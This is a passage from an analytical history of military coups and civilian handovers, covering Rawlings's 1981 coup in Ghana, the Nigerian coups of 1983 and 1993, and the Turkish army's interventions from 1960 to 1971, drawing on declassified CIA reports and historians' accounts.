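Rawlings's contacts included his followers in the June 4 Movement and his cousins, the brothers Kojo and Tsatsu Tsikata. Kojo was a retired officer with connections to militants abroad. Tsatsu taught law at the University of Ghana and often lectured on Rawlings's ideas. Chris Atim, a former student leader, edited a newsletter that supported Rawlings and introduced him to soldiers.

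The last row is unusual because a broken chain of command normally weakens whoever wants to use an army. It helped Rawlings because he needed officers to doubt that their men would obey them, and he did not need to move whole battalions by order. The events of June 1979 had given officers good reason for that doubt.

### How Limann tried to contain him

Limann's government retired Rawlings within about two months, along with other officers linked to the AFRC. Two of the most senior were Brigadier Joseph Nunoo-Mensah, the army commander, and Arnold Quainoo. Both had served in the AFRC's administration, and the CIA regarded them as moderates. The government also offered former AFRC members fully paid study abroad. This seems to have been its most successful measure, because it separated Rawlings from the colleagues who accepted.

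Rawlings refused the offer and stayed in Ghana. Security men then followed him and his cousins, driving close behind their cars. Akata-Pore says this made the public, himself included, sympathize with Rawlings. Meredith and Duodu say the government ran its propaganda campaign against Rawlings so badly that it made him look like a martyr as well as a hero.

It is hard to tell whether these measures provoked the plot. Akata-Pore thinks that Rawlings and Atim began planning in 1979, within three months of Limann taking office. He infers this from what happened next. Atim approached him in February 1980, Rawlings had already tried several times to meet him, and when they met in March or April, Rawlings told him that a coup was imminent. Akata-Pore takes this as proof that Rawlings never gave the civilians a chance. But Limann dismissed Rawlings at about the time the plot supposedly began, so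 the dismissal could have caused it. Akata-Pore has reasons to prefer the explanation that blames Rawlings, since Rawlings's government arrested him in 1982 and, by his account, killed several of his comrades.

The dismissals left the plotters with plenty of recruits. Of the seven members of the council that took power after the second coup, at least four had lost a post under Limann: Rawlings, Nunoo-Mensah, Akata-Pore, and Amartee Kwei, a trade unionist whom the government sacked over a wildcat strike and a one-day occupation of parliament. The men who started the fighting had also been thrown out of the army. The dismissals were not necessarily a mistake, since the government presumably chose people it already considered dangerous, but they achieved little by themselves. Unlike the government in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, Limann did not disband the army, so the dismissed men still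 had friends inside it and knew where the armoured cars were kept.

The CIA reports that the authorities uncovered several plots allegedly involving Rawlings, one of them shortly before the coup, but were afraid to arrest him because he was so popular. A former sergeant, Kweku Addai, gave the Reconciliation Commission an example (Ghana News Agency 2004). He said that a messenger from Rawlings approached him at his base in Takoradi on 23 December 1981 and that he told his commander. By his account, Rawlings then met him in Accra and promised him a house and four cars for his help. Addai said he reported this too, and that the authorities arrested the soldiers Rawlings had contacted but not Rawlings himself. Addai was asking the commission to reinstate him in the army, so he had something to gain from the story, but it fits the CIA's account.

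Talking Drums' *Ghana Armed Forces*, a 1983 article in a magazine hostile to Rawlings, is harsher. It claims that the government received a report in the last week of December 1981 that Rawlings and Tsikata were plotting, and did nothing. But Akata-Pore says that Limann's administration spent most of its time and resources on security. Both could be true, since a government can watch a man closely for two years and still be afraid to detain him.

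### The night of 31 December 1981

Meredith and Duodu give the fullest account of the coup. A few days before Christmas, Limann learned that Rawlings's supporters planned to strike on 30 December, the night of an all-ranks dance at Burma Camp, the army's base on the edge of Accra. He still attended as guest of honour, made no special preparations and drove home when the dance ended.

Soon afterwards, eight former members of the Reconnaissance Regiment seized three armoured cars. Talking Drums also puts the number at about eight. Meredith and Duodu say that the army had dismissed the men for bad behaviour and that they had trained in Libya and smuggled in Soviet-made rifles. The Libyan training is less certain than the rest. The CIA knew that Rawlings had visited Tripoli in 1980 and kept up loose contacts there, but the released parts of its report do not mention training.

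The coup went badly at first. The men drove around the camp calling for support and got little response, and they shot dead an officer who tried to reason with them. The camp joined them only after several hours, when word spread that Rawlings was behind them. Troops then occupied the airport, army headquarters and the radio station.

Those hours are probably the best evidence of what Rawlings had kept after handing over power. Eight men in three armoured cars could not defeat a garrison, and most of the soldiers who heard them seem to have waited to see what everyone else would do. Those who remembered June 1979 could guess from Rawlings's name that others would join him and that anyone who resisted might soon be on the losing side.

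Meredith and Duodu's claim that the government collapsed without a struggle is roughly true of Accra, but not of the whole country. Addai testified that he was among the soldiers who travelled from Takoradi to Accra to fight the coup, and that a bullet grazed his neck. The Reconciliation Commission's chapter *The Security Services* reports, without giving a date, that the army refused to treat some soldiers who had died defending the constitution as "loyal troops", which denied their families the usual benefits.

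The army was also in poor condition. Talking Drums estimates that by 1979 the army could put together only one brigade of three battalions. Soldiers never went on exercises, morale was low, and the air force and navy lacked spare parts. The best senior officers had spent the 1970s running state companies.

Many officers disliked Rawlings and blamed him for setting the ranks against them. But the general who led the resistance in 1979 died that year, and so did the colonel who presided over Rawlings's trial. Fear of being shot by their own men seems likely to have discouraged officers from fighting in 1981, though no source gives this as the reason for the weak response. The CIA found most of the troops apathetic, with none of the excitement of 1979.

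Accounts differ on how civilians felt. The CIA saw little enthusiasm for the new government, while Meredith and Duodu describe 200,000 people celebrating in an Accra square. According to Haynes (2023), in *Revolutionary populism and democracy in Ghana*, the coup appeared to have broad support at first. These accounts may describe different people, since Accra's poor had more to hope for from Rawlings than professionals did.

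### Corruption, economic collapse or a broken army?

Rawlings explained the second coup on the radio on 2 January, denouncing the "corruption and greed" of Limann's administration and its economic policies (Checole 1982, *Jerry Rawlings' Second Coup in Ghana*). He had grounds for both complaints. The government's budget forecast 70% inflation for 1981 and a deficit equal to 30% of national income, and Meredith and Duodu put inflation above 100%. Industry was running at 10 to 15% of capacity because it lacked raw materials. Word had leaked that members of the government were taking bribes from firms that printed the currency, and Limann refused to act.

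The CIA called economic conditions the catalyst for the coup. A sympathetic article in New Left Review goes further, presenting Limann's fall as a spontaneous expression of "rage and despair" by ordinary soldiers. It also claims that Limann had agreed to devalue the currency, as the International Monetary Fund wanted, and that this threatened to lower workers' living standards further. Meredith and Duodu, however, report that he refused because an earlier devaluation had led to a coup. The CIA criticised him for avoiding the reforms the fund demanded, which supports their account.

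The 1981 coup is hard to describe as "spontaneous", because the plotters had been recruiting for nearly two years and a failed attempt seems to have come only days before. The word fits the June 1979 coup much better. *Haiti* (1988), a later CIA paper, blurred this difference by describing the junior officers' coups in Ghana and Liberia together as largely spontaneous.

The economy also explains the timing less well than Rawlings suggested. Inflation was already around 100% in June 1979, according to Africa Confidential, when a yam cost two days' pay for a low-paid worker. Limann inherited the crisis, and if Akata-Pore is right, Rawlings began plotting before the new government could have made it much worse. Akata-Pore also points out that Rawlings later called other elected governments more corrupt than Limann's. Those governments did not fall to coups. The economy still mattered, because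 strikes, shortages and the threat to dismiss striking public workers used up what little support Limann had, and by December 1981 few people would take risks for him.

The rival explanation is that the 1979 rising left Ghana with an army that no government could command. The Reconciliation Commission leans this way. It found that the effects of the rising lasted throughout Limann's time in office, and wrote that the collapse of the command structure in 1979 spilled over into 1981. *Talking Drums* makes the same argument more angrily. Both probably blame Rawlings too much. GhanaWeb's summary of the commission's report quotes a finding that discipline had begun to break down under the juntas of the 1970s, and *The Security Services* adds that soldiers learned from every coup to disregard the rules.

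Limann's government could still command some of the army, so "no government could command" is too strong. Addai's commander acted on his warning, the authorities arrested the soldiers who had been recruited, and troops in Takoradi obeyed orders to march on the capital. The command structure was weak mostly in Accra, and Limann did little to strengthen it. If he had locked up Rawlings, guarded the armoured cars and put trusted officers in charge of Burma Camp, his government might well have survived that night.

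The CIA's 1988 paper gives some support for combining the two explanations. Its analysts compared Haiti with Ghana and Liberia to judge whether Haiti was heading for a coup by junior officers. All three countries had a drifting government, an unresponsive elite, corruption, economic mismanagement, and a small army whose lower ranks were in close contact. The analysts noted that many countries have such problems without a military revolt. Three other conditions that they thought had helped the plotters in Ghana and Liberia were absent in Haiti: access to weapons in the lower ranks, a popular leader in those ranks, and weak loyalty to the army as an institution. The comparison is informal and covers only three countries, but it suggests that bad government helps make a coup attractive and that the plotters' own resources help it succeed.

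Rawlings had all three of those resources in 1981, but the third worked against him as soon as he won. Within a month of the coup, his supporters on the new council were closely watching the officer corps, and the CIA was warning that moderate officers might move against him.

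## Why did Nigeria's soldiers return in 1983 and again in 1993?

Serving generals and brigadiers took power in Nigeria in 1983 and 1993, and most of their troops followed orders, whereas Rawlings had come back in Ghana with a handful of dismissed soldiers. Several of the Nigerian commanders had belonged to the military government that organised the 1979 handover.

### The timetable of 1975

In July 1975 a group of colonels overthrew General Yakubu Gowon, who had promised civilian rule by 1976 and then dropped the date. They chose three brigadiers to rule, Murtala Mohammed, Olusegun Obasanjo and Theophilus Danjuma, with Mohammed as head of state. That October Mohammed announced a five-stage transition. Plotters killed him in a failed coup four months later, and Obasanjo, his deputy, carried on with the plan. *The Management of Transition to Civil Rule by the Military in Nigeria* quotes the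 timetable, which the junta followed closely.

| Stage | What Mohammed announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New states by April 1976, a draft constitution by September 1976 | Seven new states in February 1976, the draft in September |
| 2 | Local elections without parties, then a constituent assembly, by October 1978 | Local elections in December 1976, an assembly from October 1977 to June 1978 |
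| 3 | An end to the ban on politics in October 1978 | The ban ended on 21 September 1978 |
| 4 and 5 | State and federal elections, then a handover by October 1979 | Handover on 1 October 1979 |

Civilians drafted and debated the constitution, but the junta's highest body, the Supreme Military Council, kept the power to enact it and made 17 changes before doing so. One change put the laws and acts of every military government since 1966 beyond legal challenge. A separate section made it unlawful to take control of the government except as the constitution provided. According to *Soldiers of Fortune*, Siollun's (2013) history of Nigerian military rule, the drafters wrote that section with coups in mind.

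The 1979 presidential election led to a dispute over what counted as two-thirds of Nigeria's 19 states. To win outright, a candidate needed the most votes nationally and at least 25% of the vote in two-thirds of the states, which came to 12⅔. Shehu Shagari of the National Party of Nigeria passed 25% in 12 states and fell short in a thirteenth. The electoral commission ruled that he needed only two-thirds of 25% there, and the Supreme Court upheld his victory.

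Omoigui, in *History of Civil-Military Relations Part 4*, adds that the other parties then planned to use their combined majority to take the leadership of the new parliament. Obasanjo postponed its opening to give Shagari time to negotiate, so Shagari took office with some help from the outgoing soldiers.

### Who retired and who stayed

The junta asked officers to retire if they had held the most senior governing posts or had political ambitions. Obasanjo and Danjuma left the army. But many former ministers and state governors returned to ordinary military duties, including most of the northern officers who had overthrown Gowon. Omoigui, writing with hindsight, says they went back "to lay in wait", though some of them may have meant to remain soldiers.

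In effect, the brigadiers who had fronted the government retired, while several of the colonels who had put them there stayed in the army. Siollun counts about 30 senior officers under Shagari who had sat on the last junta's ruling council or governed a state for it. They included the heads of the armed forces and the army, and the commander of the president's guards. He traces the group back to the young northern officers who took part in the coup of July 1966, and argues that they were behind every military government until 1998.

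Three of them became heads of state:

| Officer | By 1979 | December 1983 | August 1985 | August to November 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammadu Buhari | Helped to overthrow Gowon, governed Borno State, then ran the petroleum ministry | Commanded the 3rd Armoured Division, then became head of state | Lost power to Babangida | Out of power |
| Ibrahim Babangida | Led a reconnaissance regiment against Gowon and sat on the Supreme Military Council | Held a senior staff post at army headquarters, then became army chief | Became president | Retired in August |
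| Sani Abacha | Took part in the July 1966 coup and later commanded a brigade | Commanded the 9th Mechanised Brigade near Lagos and announced the coup | Commanded the 2nd Division, then became army chief | Defence secretary, then head of state |

Omoigui's *History of Civil-Military Relations in Nigeria (5)* cites estimates that the army shrank from 230,000 men in 1976 to 94,000 in 1986. The reduction did little to protect the government, because a coup needed only a few units near Lagos, then the capital, and the officers who could command them.

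### How Shagari handled the army

On paper, Shagari had more control over his soldiers than most civilian presidents who take over from a military government. The constitution made him commander-in-chief, and parliament had committees to oversee defence. But almost no civilian had supervised the armed forces since 1966. Shagari appointed a professor of mathematics as defence minister, although the officers had asked him to run the ministry himself.

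The outgoing junta had also chosen Shagari's first army chief, Alani Akinrinade. In April 1980 Shagari moved Akinrinade to another post and replaced him with his deputy, Gibson Jalo. In October 1981 he replaced Jalo with Inua Wushishi, a general from his own part of the north. After that he let Wushishi decide most postings, but chose the commander of the Brigade of Guards, which protected the president, himself. Shagari also forced out Joseph Garba, a prominent officer who had helped to overthrow Gowon while commanding that brigade.

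Siollun thinks the government might have survived if Shagari had retired the whole group early on. Obasanjo did something similar after he was elected president in 1999. But trying to dismiss 30 senior officers at once might have provoked the coup that Shagari feared.

Shagari's reluctance to discipline officers became obvious in 1983. That April, Chadian troops occupied islands in Lake Chad, and Buhari's division drove them out. Buhari also closed the border on his own authority and defied Shagari's order to reopen it. His men advanced into Chad against instructions, and he withdrew them only after two superior officers told him to. Even so, Shagari left him in command. The transport minister, Umaru Dikko, had Buhari watched and pressed Wushishi to keep him out of Lagos.

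Shagari relied on regional loyalty. Siollun lists the holders of nine senior military and security posts in December 1983. Eight were northerners, and four came from Shagari's home state of Sokoto. The CIA's *Nigeria*, a declassified report from February 1984, concluded that the men who overthrew him had received their commands because they were thought to be loyal to him.

### A plot that waited for its reasons

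The coup leaders said that Shagari's failures had forced them to act. In his radio broadcast (*The 1983 Military Coup*), Abacha (1983) accused the government of corruption and "squandermania". He complained of costly food, hospitals without drugs, and salaries that had gone unpaid for eight to twelve months in some states. In his first address as head of state, Buhari added that the recent general elections had been "anything but free and fair".

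Most of this was true. The parties accused one another of rigging the 1983 elections, usually with good reason. Oil supplied about 80% of government revenue, and output had fallen from 2.3 million barrels a day in 1979 to between 1.3 and 1.6 million in 1984, according to a second declassified paper, the CIA's *Nigeria* (August 1984). The paper put oil income at $24 billion in 1980 and forecast $14 billion for 1984. The soldiers therefore seized power while oil income was shrinking, although oil wealth may make power more tempting to soldiers.

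The same paper also blamed the juntas of the 1970s for neglecting farming and spending the oil money on wasteful industrial projects. Some of the large loans that came due under Shagari dated from the previous military government, in which Buhari had been petroleum minister.

Babangida later gave a different account of the timing. In an interview that Siollun quotes, he said, "We could have toppled that government in 1982". The officers held back because they thought the public might turn against them. They expected the politicians to rig the next election and waited, because a coup needed "frustration in the society".

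This might be the boast of a man who liked to seem far-sighted. But it undermines the official story that the 1983 election drove the army to act, and it fits another general's recollection. In September 1983 Babangida asked Major-General Domkat Bali whether the time was right for a coup, and Bali told him to give the politicians longer. When Buhari asked the same question in December, Bali said a coup would be neither premature nor unpopular.

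If Babangida is right, the officers already had the troops and the intention to take power, and were waiting until civilians would welcome them. Bad government would then explain the timing of the coup but not the plot itself. Civilians did welcome the coup, although the August paper found that their relief at Shagari's fall had not turned into active support for Buhari.

The February paper suggests that the senior officers also acted partly to forestall a coup by younger, more radical ones. Its analysts based this on the new government, which seemed preoccupied with justifying itself to the lower ranks. This doesn't contradict Babangida's account, since a group that had been waiting since 1982 would have had good reason to hurry if its juniors were about to act.

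### Money, and the offer to Obasanjo

Some of the plotters' money came from Moshood Abiola, a rich southern publisher and an old friend of Babangida. Abiola had hoped to be the ruling party's next presidential candidate, until Dikko told him that the presidency was not for sale. His newspapers attacked the government, and Babangida later confirmed that Abiola gave the plotters money as well as favourable coverage. Aliyu Mohammed, the director of military intelligence, contributed from his official budget. Omoigui also mentions what he calls unconfirmed reports that one conspirator raised money by selling import licences obtained from Shagari's government.

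Babangida also said that the plotters first offered the presidency to Obasanjo. He refused because accepting would destroy his integrity, but told them he was not stopping them. Shagari, in his memoirs, accused Obasanjo of helping to prepare the public for a coup by criticising the government so harshly. Babangida and Shagari both had reasons to spread the responsibility. If Babangida's version is accurate, Obasanjo kept his promise to stay out of power but did nothing to hold his former colleagues to it.

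It is less clear who led the plot. Time's *The Light That Failed*, published just after the coup, called Buhari its organiser, while a veteran politician whom Omoigui cites called Babangida the "moving spirit". Buhari claimed he did not learn he would be head of state until after the coup, when a plane came to fetch him from Jos. Yet in Siollun's account of Bali's movements, Buhari was already flying to Lagos on about 30 December for a meeting of senior officers. He may not have known which job he would get, but he certainly knew about the coup.

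### The last night of 1983

Some people tried to warn Shagari or defend him. A major in Buhari's division innocently reported rumours of a coup to Buhari and was detained. Babangida and Mohammed, however, visited the president late one night that autumn to assure him of the army's loyalty.

The plotters wanted to arrest Shagari without bloodshed at his residence in Abuja, the future capital. Colonel Tunde Ogbeha was to win over the commander of the guards, Colonel Bello Kaliel, but the two men missed each other while travelling. On the night of 31 December, Ogbeha ordered a guards captain, Augustine Anyogo, to arrest the president at midnight. Anyogo said that he took orders only from his commander, and warned Shagari. The guards then stopped and disarmed Ogbeha and Brigadier Ibrahim Bako, who had come in civilian clothes to make the arrest. As Anyogo drove them towards the residence, they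 met the plotters' troops, who opened fire and killed Bako. Shagari escaped and went into hiding.

None of this affected the result. In Lagos, soldiers set up roadblocks at about 2:30 a.m. and took over the radio and television stations. Wushishi, the army chief, could not resist because somebody had replaced the head of his guards overnight. The plotters, who included Kaliel's deputy, arrested Kaliel. At 7 a.m. Abacha went on the air. Shagari, still on the run, did not recognise Abacha's name, although Abacha commanded the brigade next to the capital.

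In the 1983 coup, the orders came from men whom soldiers were used to obeying. Siollun thinks this is why coups by senior officers succeed more often. In Accra two years earlier, soldiers had waited for hours to find out who was behind the shooting. In *The Nigerian Crucible*, Joseph calls the return to military rule "relatively smooth". The new government suspended the section of the constitution that prohibited seizing power. Buhari said at his first press conference that his administration was an "offshoot" of the military government that had handed over power in 1979.

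### From one general to the next

Buhari ruled for twenty months and announced no plan for civilian rule. Within weeks of the 1983 coup, the CIA had named Babangida as a possible challenger, and he overthrew Buhari on 27 August 1985. Talking Drums (1985) reported that Babangida had the support of officers in key positions, including Abacha. Omoigui, in an article reprinted in TheCable's *How Abacha and Babangida drifted apart, by military historian*, writes that Abacha reportedly asked to be made army chief in return for his support. Much of what people outside the army know about 1993 comes from this article. Omoigui wrote it in 1998, using unnamed sources and the memoir of M. C. Alli, a general in Abacha's circle, and he marks several claims as unconfirmed.

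Abacha's importance grew in April 1990, when junior officers tried to overthrow Babangida. As army chief, Abacha rallied the troops who defeated them. Babangida owed him his life and afterwards often called him "Khalifa", or successor. Later that year Babangida made him defence minister instead of army chief. This was supposed to reduce his hold on the troops, but he remained chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. He also stayed in Lagos when the government moved to Abuja in 1991. It seemed to Omoigui "as if the country had two governments".

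Babangida meanwhile postponed the handover from 1990 to 1992 and then to 1993. His government created both of the legal political parties, financed them and wrote their rules. In 1992 it cancelled the presidential primaries and barred the leading contenders. It also removed parliament's control over national security from the new constitution and deleted the section that made coups a crime. That section, which dated from 1979, had not prevented any coups, but its removal suggests the officers thought they might take power again.

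### The annulled election

Abiola, who had helped pay for the coup of 1983, stood for president in the election of 12 June 1993. Observers later called it free and fair. The electoral commission stopped announcing results after 14 of the 30 states, but a pressure group published the rest. In the full results, Abiola won 19 states and his opponent 11. On 23 June the government annulled the election.

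In his memoir, Babangida blames forces loyal to Abacha for the annulment. A book by Omo Omoruyi, a professor, quotes Babangida as saying at the time that Abacha could not bear to have Abiola, a Yoruba from the south-west, as commander-in-chief. Abacha may well have felt this way, but both accounts come from Babangida, who had the legal power to let the election result stand. TheCable's reprint names a clique of Babangida's protégés who did not want to hand over to either candidate. It describes a meeting on the night of 22 June at which most of the officers rejected a compromise. Alli, then director of military intelligence, says most soldiers disliked the annulment and wanted to return to professional duties. If so, a small group at the top overruled both the voters and much of the army.

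Protests followed, and troops shot hundreds of unarmed demonstrators in Lagos on Abacha's orders. Babangida hoped to remain commander-in-chief under an interim government, but his fellow officers refused, and on 17 August senior officers of all three services agreed that he had to leave. His departure fits the argument that juntas end when officers turn against one another, although those who forced him out did not intend to give up the army's power.

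### Shonekan's government and Abacha's army

On 26 August Babangida handed over to the businessman Ernest Shonekan. Decree 61 set up the Interim National Government and named Abacha as vice-president, defence secretary and "Senior Minister", which made him Shonekan's successor if Shonekan resigned. Shonekan never commanded the army. Omoigui says that he did not take the oath as commander-in-chief, although Abacha gave him that title in a November broadcast, when it helped Abacha to say he had inherited it.

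Babangida kept Abacha on as "an insurance against coups". He retired the other service chiefs and named General Joshua Dogonyaro, the officer who had announced the 1985 coup, as chief of defence staff to balance him. Abacha undid this arrangement in less than four weeks:

1. He let the retiring service chiefs stay until 17 September, and with their support he backdated Babangida's own retirement by a day, so that Babangida's last appointments had no force.
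2. He cancelled Dogonyaro's appointment and gave the job to Oladipo Diya, a Yoruba general from Abiola's home state. Dogonyaro soon retired.
3. By 20 September he had put new commanders in charge of all four army divisions, the Lagos garrison, the Brigade of Guards and military intelligence.

Shonekan was in Abuja and had no part in these postings. A group of officers around Abacha had begun planning Shonekan's removal as soon as he took office. They voted on who would get which post and chose Abacha as head of state. When Shonekan telephoned from a Commonwealth summit in Cyprus in October to ask about security, Abacha apparently refused most of the calls.

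The interim government tried to act like a real one, releasing detainees, promising to bring troops home from Liberia and scheduling a presidential election for 19 February 1994. On 8 November it raised the price of petrol fivefold, from 70 kobo to 3.50 naira, which set off protests. Two days later the Lagos High Court, in a case brought by Abiola and his running mate, declared the government illegal. Justice Dolapo Akinsanya reasoned that Babangida had already given up his powers in Decree 59 by the time he signed Decree 61, so Decree 61 was void.

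The government appealed, and a general strike began on 15 November. On the morning of 17 November, Abacha, Diya and Aliyu Mohammed, who was by then army chief and is generally known as Aliyu Gusau, arrived at the presidential villa with truckloads of soldiers. They met Shonekan privately, allowed him a farewell speech to his cabinet and flew him to Lagos.

Abacha probably used the ruling and the strike as his opportunity, but he cannot have got the idea from them, because he had finished replacing the commanders seven weeks earlier. The ruling also caused him a small legal problem, because if Decree 61 was void, so was his right to succeed Shonekan. In *General Abacha's Speech After Resignation of Shonekan*, Abacha (1993) dealt with this by describing a resignation followed by his own "subsequent appointment". In the same broadcast he abolished Decree 61, along with parliament, the parties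 and every elected state government.

### When the man who controls the army joins the cabinet

Shagari and Shonekan both lost power to officers of the old regime, but Shagari had started with far more control over the army. He could appoint and dismiss generals, though he mostly chose not to, and his senior commanders did pass on his orders, as Buhari eventually found in Chad. The handover gave Shonekan only the ministries, while command of the army stayed with a member of the outgoing junta who now had a civilian title.

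Babangida's reasoning had some basis. Giving the strongest general a seat in the cabinet can make him a defender of the government, and Abacha had saved Babangida in 1990. It also worked once for Shonekan, in early October, when the army arrested Colonel Abubakar Umar, who was trying to recruit officers for a coup to install Abiola. But Abacha himself plotted against the government, and the decree had made him next in line, which gave him a reason to want Shonekan gone.

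The obvious remedy was to dismiss Abacha, and according to one unconfirmed account in TheCable, Gusau and the head of the navy discussed this with Shonekan. But by then officers Abacha had picked held every major command in the army, and it is hard to see who would have carried out the order. Gusau himself came to the villa with Abacha on 17 November. Abacha's group had already decided to leave Gusau out of the top posts in the next government.

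## How did Turkey's army leave office and keep the means to intervene?

Turkey's officers wrote much more of their power into law than Nigeria's generals, who kept their hold on the army mostly by choosing who held which command. The Turkish army governed directly from 1960 to 1961 and from 1980 to 1983, and each time it left a new constitution that gave its commanders a regular say in government. Between 1960 and 1997 the army removed four elected governments, two of them without taking office itself.

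### The junta that expelled its own hardliners

The coup of 27 May 1960 came from the middle ranks. *Praetorian Army in Action* (Esen 2020), a history of the army's politics in the 1960s, traces it to a secret group that junior officers began to form in 1955. Some members worked in the army's personnel department, where they could post their friends to useful units such as the Presidential Guard Regiment. The group overthrew Prime Minister Adnan Menderes, whose Democrat Party had won every election since 1950 but had begun to censor newspapers and investigate the opposition. Few generals took part, so the plotters picked a respected one, Cemal Gürsel, as their figurehead. The commander of the Third Army, in the east, refused to join until he heard that Gürsel was in charge.

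The 38 officers of the new junta, the National Unity Committee, soon disagreed about how long to stay in power. Colonel Alparslan Türkeş and his allies wanted to rule long enough to carry out structural reforms, while several senior members wanted a quick handover to the Republican People's Party, which had governed Turkey until 1950. The factions plotted against each other all autumn, and some members were afraid to sleep in the same place two nights running. The Republicans' leader, İsmet İnönü, a former general and president, promised Gürsel that he would not stand for president, which gave Gürsel a good chance of keeping the post under civilian rule. On 13 November Gürsel's side expelled Türkeş and 13 others from the committee and sent them abroad as embassy counsellors.

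*The Military and Politics In Turkey*, a 1987 article, stresses that the officers themselves chose to withdraw to the barracks after every intervention. Esen disputes that they left voluntarily. He attributes the return to parliamentary rule to splits among the officers, and argues that İnönü helped bring it about by working with the moderates to purge the radicals. His account fits Geddes's argument that juntas end when their members fall out.

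The expulsions did not restore order in the army. The junta had forced about 5,000 officers to retire, and serving generals resented taking orders from committee members who no longer held commands. Officers formed a rival group, the Armed Forces Union, which spread quickly through the ranks. In June 1961 Gürsel tried to remove the air force commander, İrfan Tansel, a Union member. The Union demanded his return and the resignations of the defence minister and the army and navy commanders, and Gürsel gave way. The junta held office for a few more months, but the Union now had more power over the troops.

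### What the officers got in 1961

A constituent assembly adopted the new constitution on 27 May 1961, the first anniversary of the coup. Voters approved it in July by 6.3 million to 3.9 million, according to *The Turkish Constitution as Amended*. The Republicans dominated the assembly, and much of the text came from their programme. A Senate and a Constitutional Court were supposed to prevent another elected majority from abusing its power as the Democrats had. The constitution was liberal, but it also contained several provisions that favoured the officers (*The Turkish Constitution*, official English translation, 1961).

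| Provision | What the officers got | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | A description of the coup as the nation using its "right to resist" an unlawful government | An official precedent for removing elected ministers |
| Article 70 | Lifetime Senate seats for the junta's members | A bloc of senators who defended the coup and carried messages between governments and the armed forces |
| Articles 70 and 95 | A president chosen from among the members of parliament, with the right to appoint 15 senators | Gürsel qualified in 1961 through his lifetime seat, and General Cevdet Sunay in 1966 through an appointed one |
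| Article 110 | A chief of general staff who answered to the prime minister instead of the defence minister | The armed forces stayed outside the defence ministry's control |
| Article 111 | A National Security Council, where commanders met ministers under the president's chairmanship | The body through which the generals removed a government in 1997 |

Article 70 refers to a list of committee members from December 1960, a month after the expulsions, so Türkeş and his allies received no seats.

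In 1961 the National Security Council could only inform the cabinet of its opinions. Esen thinks one of its main purposes was to calm junior officers, though many scholars treat it as a way to control civilians. Junior officers had less reason to act on their own if they knew that the government consulted their generals, so the council also strengthened the generals' authority over them.

The settlement also addressed poor pay, one of the grievances behind the coup. The Armed Forces Mutual Assistance Fund (OYAK, from its Turkish initials) began in 1961 as a scheme for extra pensions and loans. It grew into a conglomerate that invested in many industries and owned a share in Renault's Turkish car plant. In the models described earlier, soldiers distrust a civilian promise of future pay because a later government can break it. OYAK was probably more reassuring, because its assets were outside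 the annual budget. It also gave officers a stake in business, and Esen connects it to the generals' increasingly conservative economic views in the 1970s. OYAK did not prevent the interventions of 1971 or 1980.

The best-known legal basis for intervention was the army's duty to protect the republic. Esen dates this duty to a law of 1935, while DW's *A coup against coups in Turkey* (2013) dates it to 1934. The junta re-enacted it in January 1961 as Article 35 of a new Internal Service Law. As translated in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish president approves removal of coup article*, it required the army to "protect and safeguard" the homeland and the republic laid down in the constitution. The article did not limit this duty to foreign enemies, and it left open who would decide when the republic was in danger. But the duty had been law for about 25 years before the army's first coup, so the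 wording alone cannot explain why officers intervened.

In September 1961, a month before the election, the junta hanged Menderes, the prime minister it had overthrown, and two of his ministers, as every later prime minister knew.

### The colonels who threatened the generals

The election of October 1961 disappointed the officers. The Republicans won 36.7% of the vote and the new Justice Party, which drew on the Democrats' old supporters, won 34.8%. The parties claiming to be the Democrats' heirs had a majority in both houses. The Armed Forces Union's Istanbul branch signed a plan to seize power before parliament could meet and to disband the junta, and its Ankara branch agreed. Sunay, the chief of general staff, stopped them by promising that the new parliament would make Gürsel president and İnönü prime minister. Parliament did so, which meant that the threat of a second coup had decided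 who would hold the two highest offices before the new civilian government existed.

This did not satisfy Colonel Talat Aydemir, the commander of the Military Academy in Ankara, who thought İnönü was too old to lead the country. Thirty-seven of the 59 officers at a meeting on 9 February 1962 signed a call for a coup. Sunay and Tansel opposed it. At another meeting nine days later, Aydemir reportedly told Sunay that the generals who supported the government did not control their own units.

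He was partly right. On 22 February the government retired Aydemir and his allies, and they rebelled the same day. His cadets were the core of the revolt, and other units in the capital joined them, including the Presidential Guard Regiment. They surrounded parliament and the presidential palace but did not enter either. The General Staff hesitated to use force because so many junior officers disliked the government. İnönü refused to negotiate and pressed the generals to stand firm. Sunay then spoke against the coup on the radio. Aydemir's friends in Istanbul backed out, and he surrendered after midnight.

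İnönü's government pardoned Aydemir, and he attempted another coup on 20 May 1963. By then he was a retired colonel with few troops, and his plan depended on capturing Ankara radio to make it look as if the coup had already succeeded. Esen reports that many officers refused to join once they saw his signature on the announcement, because they could tell from it how little support he had. By contrast, Gürsel's name had won over a doubtful army commander in 1960, and Rawlings's name would win over the soldiers at Burma Camp in 1981. Government forces soon retook the radio station. The state executed Aydemir in 1964 and expelled every cadet from the academy.

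Keeping the army intact therefore left the generals vulnerable to coups by their own colonels. Civilian leaders responded by relying more on the generals. İnönü needed Sunay to defeat Aydemir, and Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel later supported Sunay's election as president to keep the high command loyal. Esen judges that these arrangements made coups by middle-ranking officers less likely to succeed but did little to limit the commanders' ability to remove a government.

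### A memorandum instead of a coup

Demirel's Justice Party won 52.9% of the vote in 1965 and a second majority in 1969, but by 1971 strikes, student violence and splits in his party had weakened him. A group of left-wing officers planned to close all the parties and govern through a Revolutionary Council. Two senior generals, Muhsin Batur of the air force and Faruk Gürler of the land forces, reportedly gave the plan their tacit approval.

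The chief of general staff, Memduh Tağmaç, tracked the plot through the intelligence agency. He would have preferred to leave Demirel in office for the time being, but feared that doing nothing would invite a coup from below. On 9 March Gürler refused to go ahead with the left-wing plan, and Batur then backed out too. The next day Tağmaç met the senior generals and ruled out direct military rule. On 12 March he and the three service commanders issued a memorandum that demanded a reforming government and threatened to seize power if none was formed. They based the threat on the army's legal duty to protect the republic. State radio broadcast the text, and Demirel resigned the same day.

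All four commanders had signed the memorandum, so Demirel could not appeal to a loyal general as İnönü had in 1962. Neither President Sunay, a former chief of general staff, nor the opposition leaders supported him. He might have been killed if he had resisted, but he lost only his office by giving in. Parliament stayed open, he kept his party, and he was prime minister again by 1975.

The commanders, too, had good reason to prefer the memorandum to a coup, provided the government believed the threat. In the earlier worked example, ruling was worth 100 to the army but a coup was worth only 52, because it might fail, so any concession worth more than 52 would be better for the army than a coup. The memorandum also spared the generals from ordering left-wing and right-wing officers into the streets together, where they might have fought each other.

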